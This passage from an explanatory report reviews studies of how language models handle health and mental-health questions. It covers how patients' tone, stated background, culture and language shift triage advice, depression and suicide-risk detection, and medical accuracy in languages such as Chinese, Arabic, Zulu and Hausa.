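These differences don't fully explain the disagreement. The 2026 paper also reports that rewording often made the models recommend more unnecessary care. When a patient with stomach pain after a spicy lunch sounded less certain, all five models started recommending tests or referrals. But when a cancer patient with a week of painful swallowing sounded less certain, four of the five, including GPT-4o, stopped recommending a visit and tests. In both cases, the majority recommendation among physicians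 stayed the same.

The 2025 paper explicitly avoids claiming that any particular change will reliably push advice in one direction. The safest reading of both papers is that the models' advice became less dependable, and that whether a patient got too much or too little care varied with the model, the question and the illness.

### When the patient's background is stated outright

In these tests, a patient's circumstances showed mainly through style or pronouns. Mahmud Omar and colleagues stated them directly in research published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background and the same clinical details. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations.

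UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that these patterns were consistent across all nine models.

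*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, a smaller experiment on digestive complaints, found a similar pattern for mental health. Ten models gave 136,000 responses to cases with 34 different patient descriptions. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for the comparison group, and 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients. Odds 1.5 times as high would raise a 20% chance of this recommendation to about 27%.

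The direction of the difference depends on both the patient's group and the kind of care. A homeless patient may get an unwanted psychiatric assessment, while a low-income patient may not be offered a useful scan. Some differences could be reasonable, since a homeless patient has no easy place to rest and may need more help. A high income is much harder to justify as a reason for a scan.

Here the model interprets the message correctly but gives too much weight to a label, such as an income category. A hospital could remove that label from the record before the model reads it, but a patient's way of writing is harder to remove because that would mean rewriting the message.

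### Does tone carry medical information?

It is hard to guarantee that a message keeps its meaning when its tone changes. In the swallowing example, "difficulty swallowing" became "some difficulty swallowing", which sounds milder. In the 2025 paper, a patient who wrote "I've developed a rash" only thinks so in the altered version. A model's response to such changes is therefore not necessarily a mistake. The physicians' majority answer stayed the same, which is some reassurance, but they could only answer yes or no. A physician might recommend a visit in both cases but want one of the patients to come sooner.

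Tone can also matter when it says nothing about the illness itself, because it affects how literally to take the rest of the message. Suppose 10% of the people who contact a clinic have an emergency. Patients who describe things accurately write "worst pain ever" in 50% of emergencies and 2% of other cases. Patients who exaggerate write it in 80% of emergencies and 40% of other cases. The chance that someone who uses the phrase has an emergency is then:

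accurate patient: (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 74%

exaggerating patient: (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 18%

A good reader should therefore use style to interpret the symptoms. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. Its simulated patients reported symptoms accurately, exaggerated them out of anxiety, played them down, or worried like someone who has read too much about illness online. The patient's style was independent of the true urgency, which had four levels from routine to emergency.

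Among seven open-weight models, the larger ones were better at recognising a patient's writing style, but they didn't reliably use it to judge urgency. They tended to rate moderately urgent cases too close to the extremes. Asking a model to consider the style it had inferred could help. Models made worse assessments when they took part in the conversation than when they only read the patient's messages.

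Outside a simulation, nobody tells the reader of a message which patients exaggerate. One of the Reddit posts in the 2025 paper came from a 21-year-old woman who described a seizure in detail. She wrote that a nurse practitioner had insisted she only fainted, and that her family treated her as if she were faking illnesses. A model that has learned to discount dramatic messages will also discount the accurate ones, and so misread those patients, even if most dramatic writers do exaggerate. In a triage system, a sensible response to doubt would be to ask another question before lowering the urgency.

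### How realistic are the tests?

Language models wrote all the changes of tone, so the results may partly reflect how the models imitate anxious or dramatic people. In one example from the 2026 paper, a patient's arms "really sometimes hurt", which few people would say. The typing errors are also artificial. A program inserted letters at random, producing words such as "somekthing", whereas a person writing in a second language is more likely to choose the wrong word or verb form. These tests show that small changes to the text can alter the advice, but they are a poor guide to how much worse the advice is for real patients with limited English. Cases retold in patients' own words would be a closer test.

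The three MIT experiments also cover only English, and the triage questions reduce advice to "yes" or "no". A chatbot might answer all three questions the same way for two patients and still give one of them a clearer warning about when to call an ambulance.

The models tested are now old. The most capable commercial model in the MIT experiments was GPT-4o, from 2024, and the others in the 2026 paper were open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Newer systems may be less sensitive to writing style, since GPT-5.5 lost much less accuracy than GPT-4o on reasoning questions in African American English. But that result doesn't show how current chatbots respond to patients' messages.

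## Do AI systems recognise distress across cultures and languages?

A doctor unsure about a patient's chest pain can order a blood test, but no such test exists for depression. Psychiatrists have to rely on the patient's description, an examination of mood and thinking, and the behaviour they observe, as the letter *Biomarkers in psychiatry* explained when the American diagnostic manual was in its fourth edition. The current fifth edition still defines disorders mainly by their symptoms. Researchers were still looking for biological markers when García-Gutiérrez, Navarrete and colleagues published a 2020 review with the same title, *Biomarkers in Psychiatry*. A chatbot usually has only the patient's words, and if it misreads them, no later test will reveal the error.

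### Idioms of distress

Many people with depression don't use the word and often describe something physical instead. A study of Turkish-speaking immigrants in Britain takes its title, *An ox sitting on One's chest*, from this kind of description. Its participants also spoke of "nerves" and of *sıkıntı*, a general sense of dread. *Rethinking pathways to well-being* used an Iraqi questionnaire with items on a "squeezed heart", which is close to anxiety, and a "tired soul", which is close to moderate or severe depression. The review *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups* found that people often described depression as physical pain or in language about the heart. A model can't safely treat all such phrases as metaphors, because a heavy feeling in the chest can also be a sign of a heart attack.

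An idiom of distress also can't simply be translated as a diagnosis. In Zimbabwe, Shona speakers use *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", for both a symptom and a cause of emotional illness. According to *“Thinking a Lot” Among the Khwe of South Africa*, over 130 studies from around the world mention similar expressions. Many South Asians speak of "tension", but a review found that the word meant something closer to lasting stress than to a symptom of depression. A chatbot that translated every mention of "tension" as "depression" would misread these speakers too.

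Some distressed people also lack the signs in standard descriptions of depression. In interviews described in *Depression in Aboriginal men in central Australia*, the men often spoke of worry, grief and a weakened spirit, but seldom of guilt, hopelessness or loss of pleasure. *Tension and Other Idioms of Distress Among Slum Dwelling Young Men* points out that the usual criteria for depression come mostly from research in North America and Europe. A model could learn these criteria perfectly and still fail to recognise distress in men like those interviewed.

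### The word "I" and depression

Differences can also appear in ordinary words, not only in idioms. Many studies have found that people with depression use "I", "me" and "my" more often, so software that screens social media for depression can use these words as a sign. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether this holds for both Black and white Americans. They recruited 868 Facebook users, half Black and half white, with similar ages and genders in the two groups. Participants shared their status updates and completed the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on depression symptoms.

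White users with more severe depression used "I" words more, but Black users with more severe depression did not. Black users used these words more often overall, and their use varied about as much from person to person as white users' did, so a lack of variation can't explain the result. The researchers also examined 23 groups of words about negative emotions that were linked to depression in the whole sample. Five of these, including words about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging, were linked to depression only among white users.

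The researchers then trained models to predict depression scores from one group's posts and tested the models on both groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Training posts | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| From white users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| From Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

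Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for. The better model accounted for about 15% of the variation in depression scores among white users, while neither model accounted for even 2% among Black users. Training on Black users' own posts did not close the gap. Models based on BERT, an early language model, showed the same pattern and were slightly less accurate.

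A shortage of posts from Black users doesn't seem to have been the only problem, because the second row of the table isn't the reverse of the first. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black Americans' language at all, or may show in features they didn't measure, such as other kinds of words, tone of voice or speed of speech. For the word "I", they point to research suggesting that European Americans tend to see the self as independent, while Black Americans draw on two views of it.

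The PHQ-9 might also measure depression less well in one group, in which case the labels would be partly at fault. Differences in income or education could contribute too, since the researchers matched the groups only on age and gender. A sample larger than 434 people per group might reveal weaker signs of depression, but sample size alone doesn't explain the gap, because the same number of white users was enough to train a much better model. In Chen and colleagues' terms, much of the error for Black users may be noise, which more posts of the same kind would not remove.

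### Moods in eleven languages

This problem is harder for language models when the language changes too. For *Lost without translation* (2025), Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues collected 247 phrases in 11 languages used in India, including 73 in Bengali, 66 in Hindi and 11 in English. Each phrase was an answer to the question "how has your mood been for the past two weeks?" and represented one of four states: depression, normal mood, elated mania or irritable mania. Most came from mental health professionals, who wrote down what their patients typically say.

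The researchers turned each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used a method called k-means to sort the embeddings into four clusters. K-means places four centres among the phrases, assigns each phrase to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the middle of its phrases. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. It does not use the correct moods to form the clusters. The researchers then named each cluster after its most common mood and checked how well the clusters matched the four states.

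The match score combined four measures. Half of it came from the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often the clusters correctly group or separate pairs of phrases, corrected for chance. An index near 0 means the sorting is no better than random, and 1 means a perfect match.

| Version of the phrases | Embedding model | Score | Phrases in the right mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in Indian scripts | IndicBERT | 0.002 | 31% |
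| Original, in Roman letters | Gemini | 0.003 | not given |
| English, by the Indian model Sarvam-M | Gemini | 0.107 | not given |
| English, by Sarvam's translation service | Gemini | 0.114 | not given |
| English, by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini | 0.601 | 80% |
| English, by bilingual psychiatrists | Gemini | 0.616 | 81% |
| Chinese, from the psychiatrists' English | Qwen3 | 0.671 | 84% |

The first result is no better than labelling every phrase as depression, which would have been right 30% of the time because 75 of the 247 phrases described it. Good translation raised accuracy to about 80%, and a second translation into Chinese raised it a little further, though that version also used a different embedding model. Models made for Indian languages did badly as embedding models and translators. The researchers blame training text drawn from sources such as Wikipedia and online news, which contain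 little everyday talk about feelings.

The choice of embedding model mattered even in English. With the psychiatrists' translations, a smaller multilingual model scored 0.264, less than half Gemini's score on the same phrases.

### What the clusters show

Shivaprakash and colleagues conclude that current models can't meaningfully represent moods expressed in Indian languages, but their clustering test doesn't support so broad a claim. K-means groups phrases by the largest differences in the numbers that represent them, and in a mixture of 11 languages, the largest difference may well be the language. Two Tamil phrases could be grouped together because of their shared language, even if one is cheerful and the other despairing. Translating everything into English removes that difference and leaves mood as the most obvious way to divide the phrases.

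The paper's own examples suggest that this happened. It lists 23 phrases from the test in Indian scripts. The method put the six in Kannada, Malayalam and Tamil under "normal mood" and the other 17 under "depression". Those three languages are all Dravidian, but the split by language family isn't perfect, because the only other Dravidian phrase in the list, in Telugu, was put under "depression". Even the English phrase "pretty stable for a change" was put there. The embeddings may have contained information about mood that the method could not find. Clustering each language separately would be a fairer test.

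Spelling may also have caused some problems. Software converted the phrases from Roman letters into Indian scripts, and in several Hindi phrases it turned *mann*, meaning "mind" or "heart", into a word for "respect". But results were no better for the phrases in Roman letters, so spelling can't be the main explanation.

The translation results are more convincing, because every phrase compared was in English and the embedding model stayed the same. Sarvam's translations evidently lost much of the information about mood, while Gemini's kept nearly as much as the psychiatrists' did. Gemini's result also counts against the broad conclusion, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, must have picked up the mood of most of the original phrases to translate them so well.

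A test of an embedding model is only indirect evidence about a chatbot, which can use the rest of a conversation or ask what the person meant. Good clustering would also be weak evidence that a chatbot's replies were safe, since it shows only that a model can separate four broad moods in short phrases. Even a fluent speaker couldn't tell the mood from some of the phrases. "Bohat acha hai" ("it's very good"), for instance, was labelled as normal mood, but all three of the best methods put it under elated mania. Many others, such as "mood kharaab hai" ("mood is bad"), are plain statements, so the test provides less evidence about idioms than the paper suggests.

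Translation can also cause misreadings. The psychiatrists translated the Hindi "mann udaas hai" as "my heart is sad" in one place and "my heart is heavy" in another. "My heart is heavy" is good English, but it adds a metaphor that a system could mistake for a heart complaint if it took the words literally.

### The same post in English and Chinese

English and Chinese both have vast amounts of training text, so a difference in how models handle them is less likely to come from a shortage of data. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Xu and Hu tested GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B on English social media posts and machine translations of them into Chinese. The posts were already labelled as showing minimal, mild, moderate or severe depression. Each model rated both versions, with instructions in the matching language.

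Overall accuracy barely differed between the two languages. GPT-4o was right about 45% of the time in English and 43% in Chinese, and Qwen3 about 45% and 42%. But both models underrated the severity of depression more often in Chinese. GPT-4o underrated 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the counts were 46 and 17. The difference was largest for moderate and severe depression, where an underestimate matters most. For minimal and mild depression, the models tended to overrate severity in both languages, but less so in Chinese.

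The models also gave more stigmatising answers to questionnaires about mental illness in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o scored higher in Chinese on all seven measures, and Qwen3 on six. On a five-point scale of the shame people feel about seeking psychological help, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English. Qwen3 was also worse at spotting stigma in Chinese, detecting 44% of stigmatising conversations, compared with 55% in English.

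Xu and Hu suggest that Chinese training text contains different attitudes to mental illness and different ways of expressing distress. This would fit the results, but they tested only two models and didn't examine any training data. An alternative translation gave broadly the same pattern, though the size of the differences varied. The posts were originally written in English, so the experiment shows that the language of a prompt can change the rating, but not how well the models understand what depressed Chinese speakers write.

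An AI system's answers may differ between languages without being wrong. For *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should be the same in every language or adapt to culture. Anthropologists favoured adapting them, while medical professionals and language researchers were divided. Bui and colleagues also found no research showing which approach serves patients better.

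However, cultural differences are a weak justification for the lower ratings in Chinese. Xu and Hu cite research which found that Chinese patients with depression tend to report more physical symptoms, while North American patients tend to report more psychological ones. If open statements of despair are less common in Chinese, a reader who considered culture would have reason to rate such a statement as more serious.

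### Translated data and invented patients

Because most mental health datasets are in English, researchers often translate them to test or train systems in other languages. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much translation worsens classification. They used eight collections of posts about depression or suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. They translated each collection into English and back, then compared how well seven models classified the original and retranslated posts.

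Every model generally did worse on the retranslated posts. When the models reasoned step by step, GPT-4o's score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell by exactly 0.07 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by exactly 0.06 on each of the eight collections. Separate experiments in six languages would rarely agree so closely, and the identical drops contradict the paper's statement that the loss varied by language. Until someone repeats the work, it is weak evidence of how much translation lowers scores.

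Researchers can also get data by inventing patients. Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, took 12 English descriptions of fictional patients with different levels of depression and made American, Chinese, Bangladeshi and Indian versions, changing only the nationality and the language. GPT-4o-mini interviewed each patient in English, Mandarin, Bengali or Hindi. Five models then read the interviews in pairs, 66 in each language, and judged which patient was more depressed.

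| Judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98% | 85% | 67% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 76% | 65% | 45% |

The percentages leave out pairs that a judge called a tie. All five models were most accurate in English. Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing the nationality and language isn't enough to make reliable data, because the signs of depression become less clear. They acknowledge that the judges' own errors may also contribute, and the table suggests that these errors were the main problem in Bengali. Llama did no better than chance on the Bengali interviews, but GPT-4o-mini judged 61 of the 66 pairs correctly, only two fewer than in English, so the interviews must have contained most of the information needed.

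Even a perfect score would not make such patients realistic. Apart from the two changes, the descriptions remained in English, and no native speaker or clinician checked the interviews. An invented Bangladeshi patient could express depression in fluent Bengali exactly as an American would, and never mention "tension". A system trained on these interviews would learn how Americans express depression, translated into Bengali.

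### Missed suicide risk

The worst misreading in this field is to miss that someone is suicidal, and there is little evidence on whether this happens more often in some languages. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) notes that most datasets on suicide risk consist of single social media posts, without the conversation around them. Studies of multilingual services may cover only one language. For example, an analysis of the Sahar helpline, which answers in Hebrew and Arabic, used only the Hebrew chats.

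In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (September 2026), Ma, El Hachem and colleagues made a rare direct comparison between languages, using calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention helpline. They fine-tuned five language models on transcripts of calls in Levantine Arabic, and separately on English translations of the same calls. The models had to identify high-risk callers, meaning those who had told the operator about a method, an intention or a plan. The test set contained 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk.

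| Model | High-risk calls found in Arabic (of 18) | Found in English translation (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 8 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 10 | 16 |
| AceGPT, 8 billion | 6 | 14 |
| AceGPT, 70 billion | 12 | 12 |

Four of the five models found more high-risk callers in the English text, even though translation had added a step in which errors could arise. The four included one of the two AceGPT models, which had extra training in Arabic. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models' greater exposure to English may make up for what translation loses.

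The difference between Arabic and English is far from certain. All five models judged the same 18 callers, so their results aren't independent. For the best model in each language, the plausible ranges for the share of high-risk callers found overlap, at 44% to 84% in Arabic and 67% to 97% in English.

Some of the missed calls may also be easy to recover. Given one high-risk call and one other call, the best Arabic model would rate the high-risk call as riskier about 91% of the time, compared with 93% for the best English one. It evidently told the callers apart almost as well, but was less likely to answer "yes". A helpline could catch more high-risk calls by lowering the level at which the model raises an alarm, though this would also produce more false alarms.

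Neither version shows how well the models would do with perfect transcripts. A speech recogniser from the Whisper family produced the Arabic text, and nobody measured its errors on speech that included dialect, crying and people talking over each other. The models were scored against the operators' own assessments, so a model that matched them would miss any risk the operators had missed.

The best models were worse at identifying callers with milder suicidal thoughts, such as a wish to be dead without any plan, than at identifying high-risk callers. Ma and colleagues think this is because people speak directly about a plan but express a vaguer wish in words that resemble ordinary distress. Idioms and taboos are also likely to differ most between cultures when people speak indirectly.

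### When the model supplies the cause

A system can recognise that someone is in distress and still misread why. In *CompAIssionate Other* (November 2026), Goel, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models make assumptions about people who mention their identity. They collected 1,154 English posts from people expressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 153 from people who were lonely or distressed but not suicidal. They then added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant", "I'm Black", "I'm White" or "I'm a teacher" to the start of each post and compared the replies of six models.

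Each model's recognition of suicide risk differed by less than 2 percentage points between marginalised groups, such as Muslims or gay people, and majority groups, such as Christians or straight people. Recognition varied much more between models, from about 50% for Phi-4-mini to at least 96% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models also offered crisis helplines to marginalised and majority groups at nearly equal rates.

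The models' explanations for the distress did change with the identity the writer stated. One writer was worried about rent, a relationship and recovering from surgery. When the post began "I'm White", the reply mentioned "financial worries", but when it began "I'm an immigrant", the same model mentioned "your immigration status". Another post described shame about emotions. When its writer said they were bisexual, the reply described shame about "your bisexuality". Nothing in the posts suggested that immigration status or bisexuality explained the distress.

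Most replies did not blame the writer's identity for their distress. Across all six models, 1.9% of replies to suicidal posts on Reddit blamed a marginalised identity, compared with 0.2% for a majority identity. For posts without suicidal content, the figures were 5.8% and 0.3%. Immigrants fared worst. On the second collection of posts, about self-harm, Gemini 3.8 Flash blamed immigrant status in 34% of its replies, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 20%. Yet fewer than 3% of replies to immigrants mentioned a source of help specifically for them, compared with 15% to 28% of replies to LGBTQ+ writers.

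The models blamed being a student or a teacher at most 1.4% of the time, which suggests that they were relying on beliefs about particular groups, not just making the reasonable assumption that a writer who opens with "I'm an immigrant" thinks it's relevant. Those beliefs have some basis, since discrimination harms the mental health of many people, and some of the unsupported explanations may have been true of the writer. Goel and colleagues didn't ask anyone how the replies felt to read.

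When the researchers gave the models instructions developed with a clinician, the models blamed a marginalised identity in less than 1% of replies to the suicidal and self-harm posts, but they also mentioned people's identities less often overall. A model might therefore fail to ask about discrimination when it really is the cause of someone's distress.

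## Is health advice worse in languages with little training data?

Mood is difficult to judge in any language, but questions about malaria drugs or tuberculosis treatment usually have a right answer, so it is easier to check whether a model answers them less accurately in another language. Most models do, especially in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech to train on. Hausa is one of these, despite having tens of millions of speakers in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. How much worse the advice gets now depends heavily on the model. The best commercial models lose only a little accuracy in Swahili, while small models that run on an ordinary computer can become almost useless in Hausa.

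### The gap in 2023

An early test found a wide gap between health advice in English and in other languages, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers. In *Better to Ask in English*, Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023) translated 2,070 English health questions, with answers from trusted medical sources, into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. They named this benchmark XLingHealth and put the questions in all four languages to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They also used GPT-3.5 to compare its own answers with the reference answers.

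| GPT-3.5's answer, compared with the reference | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More complete and appropriate | 90% | 80% | 77% | 54% |
| Less complete and appropriate | 6% | 11% | 12% | 28% |
| Contradictory | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Contradictions were ten times as common in Hindi as in English. The largest of the three question sets produced 3 in English and 47 in Hindi. But far more Hindi speakers would have received an answer that lacked detail than a wrong one.

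GPT-3.5 may have marked answers less reliably in some languages than in others. Its labels matched those of medical experts about 94% of the time in English, 84% in Hindi and 78% in Chinese, and the researchers found only one expert to check the Hindi. Some of the measured gap between languages could therefore come from the marking.

The mix of training text that developers choose may explain the result in Chinese, since Chinese has no shortage of digital text. According to *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), English sources supplied over 92% of the training text for GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5.

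### Where the gap stands now

The most careful recent comparison is *HealMed* (2026), a set of 1,000 medical questions and tasks in nine languages. Software translated the English originals into the other eight languages, and two medical experts fluent in both languages reviewed each translation. The researchers tested 14 models on the 600 items with fixed answers. The table shows the accuracy of seven of these models, averaged across the six sources of the items.

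| Model | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 86% | 85% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 83% | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86% | 82% | 82% | 73% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 71% | 65% | 61% | 50% |
| MedGemma, 27 billion | 77% | 68% | 61% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 77% | 70% | 45% | 26% |

The first four are commercial models and the other three are open-weight. Each model's gap is the difference between its average in six languages with more digital text and its average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The five commercial models the researchers tested had gaps of 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points. The gaps for the other nine ranged from 9.7 points for Gemma to 26.8 for Qwen2.5.

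These averages make the commercial models look slightly better than they are, because they include Thai, in which models did about as well as in Chinese or Japanese. In Zulu, the five commercial models scored 6 to 13 points lower than in English. Claude Sonnet 5's error rate rose from 14% in English to 27% in Zulu.

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its accuracy in languages with little training data. Qwen2.5 is much larger than Gemma and did better in English, but its accuracy in Zulu was about half of Gemma's. Medical training doesn't solve the problem either. MedGemma, which Google built from Gemma 3, was 6 points more accurate than Gemma in English in this test but 9 points less accurate in Zulu.

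Some of the lowest scores are probably due to models not following instructions. Another Qwen model scored 1% on one set of multiple-choice questions in Zulu, far worse than random guessing. The instructions, also in Zulu, asked for a single letter, and the model evidently often gave something else. Such a reply would be no more useful than an incorrect answer, but a user could at least see that something had gone wrong.

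When ten of the models wrote free-text answers to other questions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored about the same in both groups of languages. The other eight did worse in the group with less text. Across all ten, 10% of English answers scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu, often because of wrong medical terms or broken sentences. A language model gave these scores, and the researchers compared its scores with those of medical experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. In Japanese, its scores barely correlated with the experts', so the figures for Swahili and Zulu are uncertain.

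Translation also affects the results. When experts corrected the translated questions, accuracy changed by an average of 4 to 6 points in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. That is as large as the leading models' gap between languages. Some of the change may be due to chance, since each model answered each version only once.

### Why some models cope better

A model doesn't need to learn all its medicine separately in each language. The HealMed team looked at the written reasoning of HuatuoGPT-o1, an open medical model. It usually reasoned in Japanese when answering questions in Japanese, but when it answered in Thai, all seven visible chains of reasoning were in English. A model that works this way can use medical knowledge learned in English to help a Thai patient, as long as it understands the question and can write a clear answer in Thai.

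Training models to reason step by step may help narrow the gap between languages. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the only model tested with no overall gap. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had one of the smallest gaps. The paper suggests that models trained mainly on English text learn to reason better in English and carry only part of that skill into other languages, even ones they write fluently.

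Newer commercial models also seem to do better than older ones. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages on questions based on MedlinePlus, a US government health website with professional translations. In one test, each multiple-choice question included a confident hint pointing to a wrong answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash, released in 2024, was right 74% of the time in English, 68% in Spanish and 63% in Hindi, but only 57% to 58% in Hausa, Swahili and Somali. An open-weight Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters fell by a similar amount, from 67% in English to about 51% in the same three African languages.

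On HealMed, the newer Gemini 3 Flash scored only 4 points lower in Swahili than in English. This result can't be compared directly with CLINIC's, because CLINIC's test also measured how well a model resists a misleading hint. But CLINIC shows that commercial models have not always performed well in low-resource languages.

### Malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in Hausa

HealMed's questions came mostly from exams and research datasets, and its open-weight models were mostly too large for an ordinary computer. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, tested smaller models on questions closer to those a patient in northern Nigeria might ask. They wrote 12 questions in English, four each on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, and a fluent speaker wrote matching versions in Hausa. Each disease had the same four kinds of question:

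- A knowledge question asked how to treat the disease.
- An emergency question described a danger sign, such as a child with malaria who could not drink.
- A leading question invited a harmful answer. A tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months, for example, asked whether to stop treatment, which should last six.
- A question about traditional medicine asked whether a local remedy was enough.

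The researchers ran five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters locally, without connecting to a company's servers. Two of these, MedGemma and BioMistral, had extra medical training. For comparison, they used one leading commercial model through Google's Gemini service.

Two fluent Hausa speakers scored every answer against Nigerian treatment guidelines, without seeing each other's scores. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partial answer, 0 for a wrong, missing or unintelligible answer, and −1 for a harmful answer. Recommending chloroquine for malaria counted as harmful, for example, because the guidelines prohibit it.

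| | Average score in English | Average score in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| One leading model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

All five small models did much worse in Hausa, but they failed in different ways. MedGemma returned nothing for most of the questions before timing out. Llama 3.1 answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili, an unrelated language. BioMistral wrote text that the raters could not recognise as any expected language. Gemma 2 held up best, with its score falling from 1.83 to 0.67, while Qwen2.5's fell from 1.83 to −0.33.

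In Hausa, the small models were usually no help and sometimes dangerous. The paper describes them as harmful on average, but their score of −0.03 is practically 0, the score for a useless answer, and the second rater's scores averaged slightly above 0, at 0.18.

### How strong is the Hausa evidence?

The comparison with the leading model rests on only eight of its answers, because errors in the commercial service cut its test short. The other 120 of the 128 answers came from five small models, which answered 24 questions each. The published averages fit exactly if the eight were the leading model's answers to the tuberculosis questions, four in each language. Its Hausa score of 1.75 would then come from three correct answers and one partial one.

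On the tuberculosis questions alone, the small models scored 1.60 in English and 0.05 in Hausa by the same calculation, so the leading model was still far ahead. But this experiment provides no evidence of how that model would handle malaria or sickle cell disease in Hausa. The evidence for the small models' drop in Hausa is stronger, because the drop appeared in all five models and for all three diseases. Most of these models date from 2024, however, and newer small models may do better.

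Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the class of model is the problem, not the language. Their results show that a model can learn to give good medical advice in Hausa. But the small models did well in English, so their size alone can't be the cause either. A shortage of Hausa text probably harms small models more because they have less capacity to apply what they learned in other languages.

The estimate of harm is less certain than the scores. The first count found harmful answers in 5% of the small models' English responses and 38% of their Hausa ones. The raters agreed on whether an answer was harmful in 83% of cases, which sounds high. But both considered most answers harmless, so they would have agreed about 78% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, allows for this:

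kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.828 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. For the correctness scores, it was 0.70.

The two raters disagreed almost entirely about broken or evasive replies to emergencies. One rater counted such a reply as harmful because the patient would not learn to seek help, while the other looked only for harmful content. The researchers then decided that failing to give urgent advice in an emergency was harmful, but that gibberish in reply to other questions was not. Under this rule, 25% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful. The rule is sensible, but the researchers wrote it after seeing the disagreements. Neither rater had formal clinical qualifications.

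### Confident wrong answers

A reader will probably ignore an answer in the wrong language, but may act on a fluent one that is false. Gabriel and colleagues therefore propose a measure that counts only errors a reader is likely to believe:

dangerous confidence rate = answers that are wrong, confident and without suitable caution / all answers

Suppose two models each get 30 of 100 questions wrong. The first gives 25 gibberish answers and 5 confident falsehoods, while the second gives 5 gibberish answers and 25 confident falsehoods. Their rates of confident falsehoods are 5% and 25%, but they would look equally safe if judged by an ordinary error rate, which is 30% for both.

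The paper defines this rate but gives no value for any of the models. It reports that harmful answers were common from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, while the two medical models more often produced nothing usable. Many safety tests would not detect this difference, because they check whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Someone who asks how to treat a feverish child needs a correct answer, so a refusal would also be a failure.

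### Who gets which model?

Small local models are attractive where internet access is poor because they need no connection once installed. Gabriel and colleagues argue that people in such places will therefore rely on the models that handle their languages worst. English speakers with good connections can use leading models, though they need them less because even the small models did fairly well in English.

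The argument is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure which models people in northern Nigeria use. Some organisations there do build on small models. HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, developed models for maternal health and vaccination from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*). The Llama model of this size sometimes answered Hausa questions in Swahili, though HelpMum trained its versions further.

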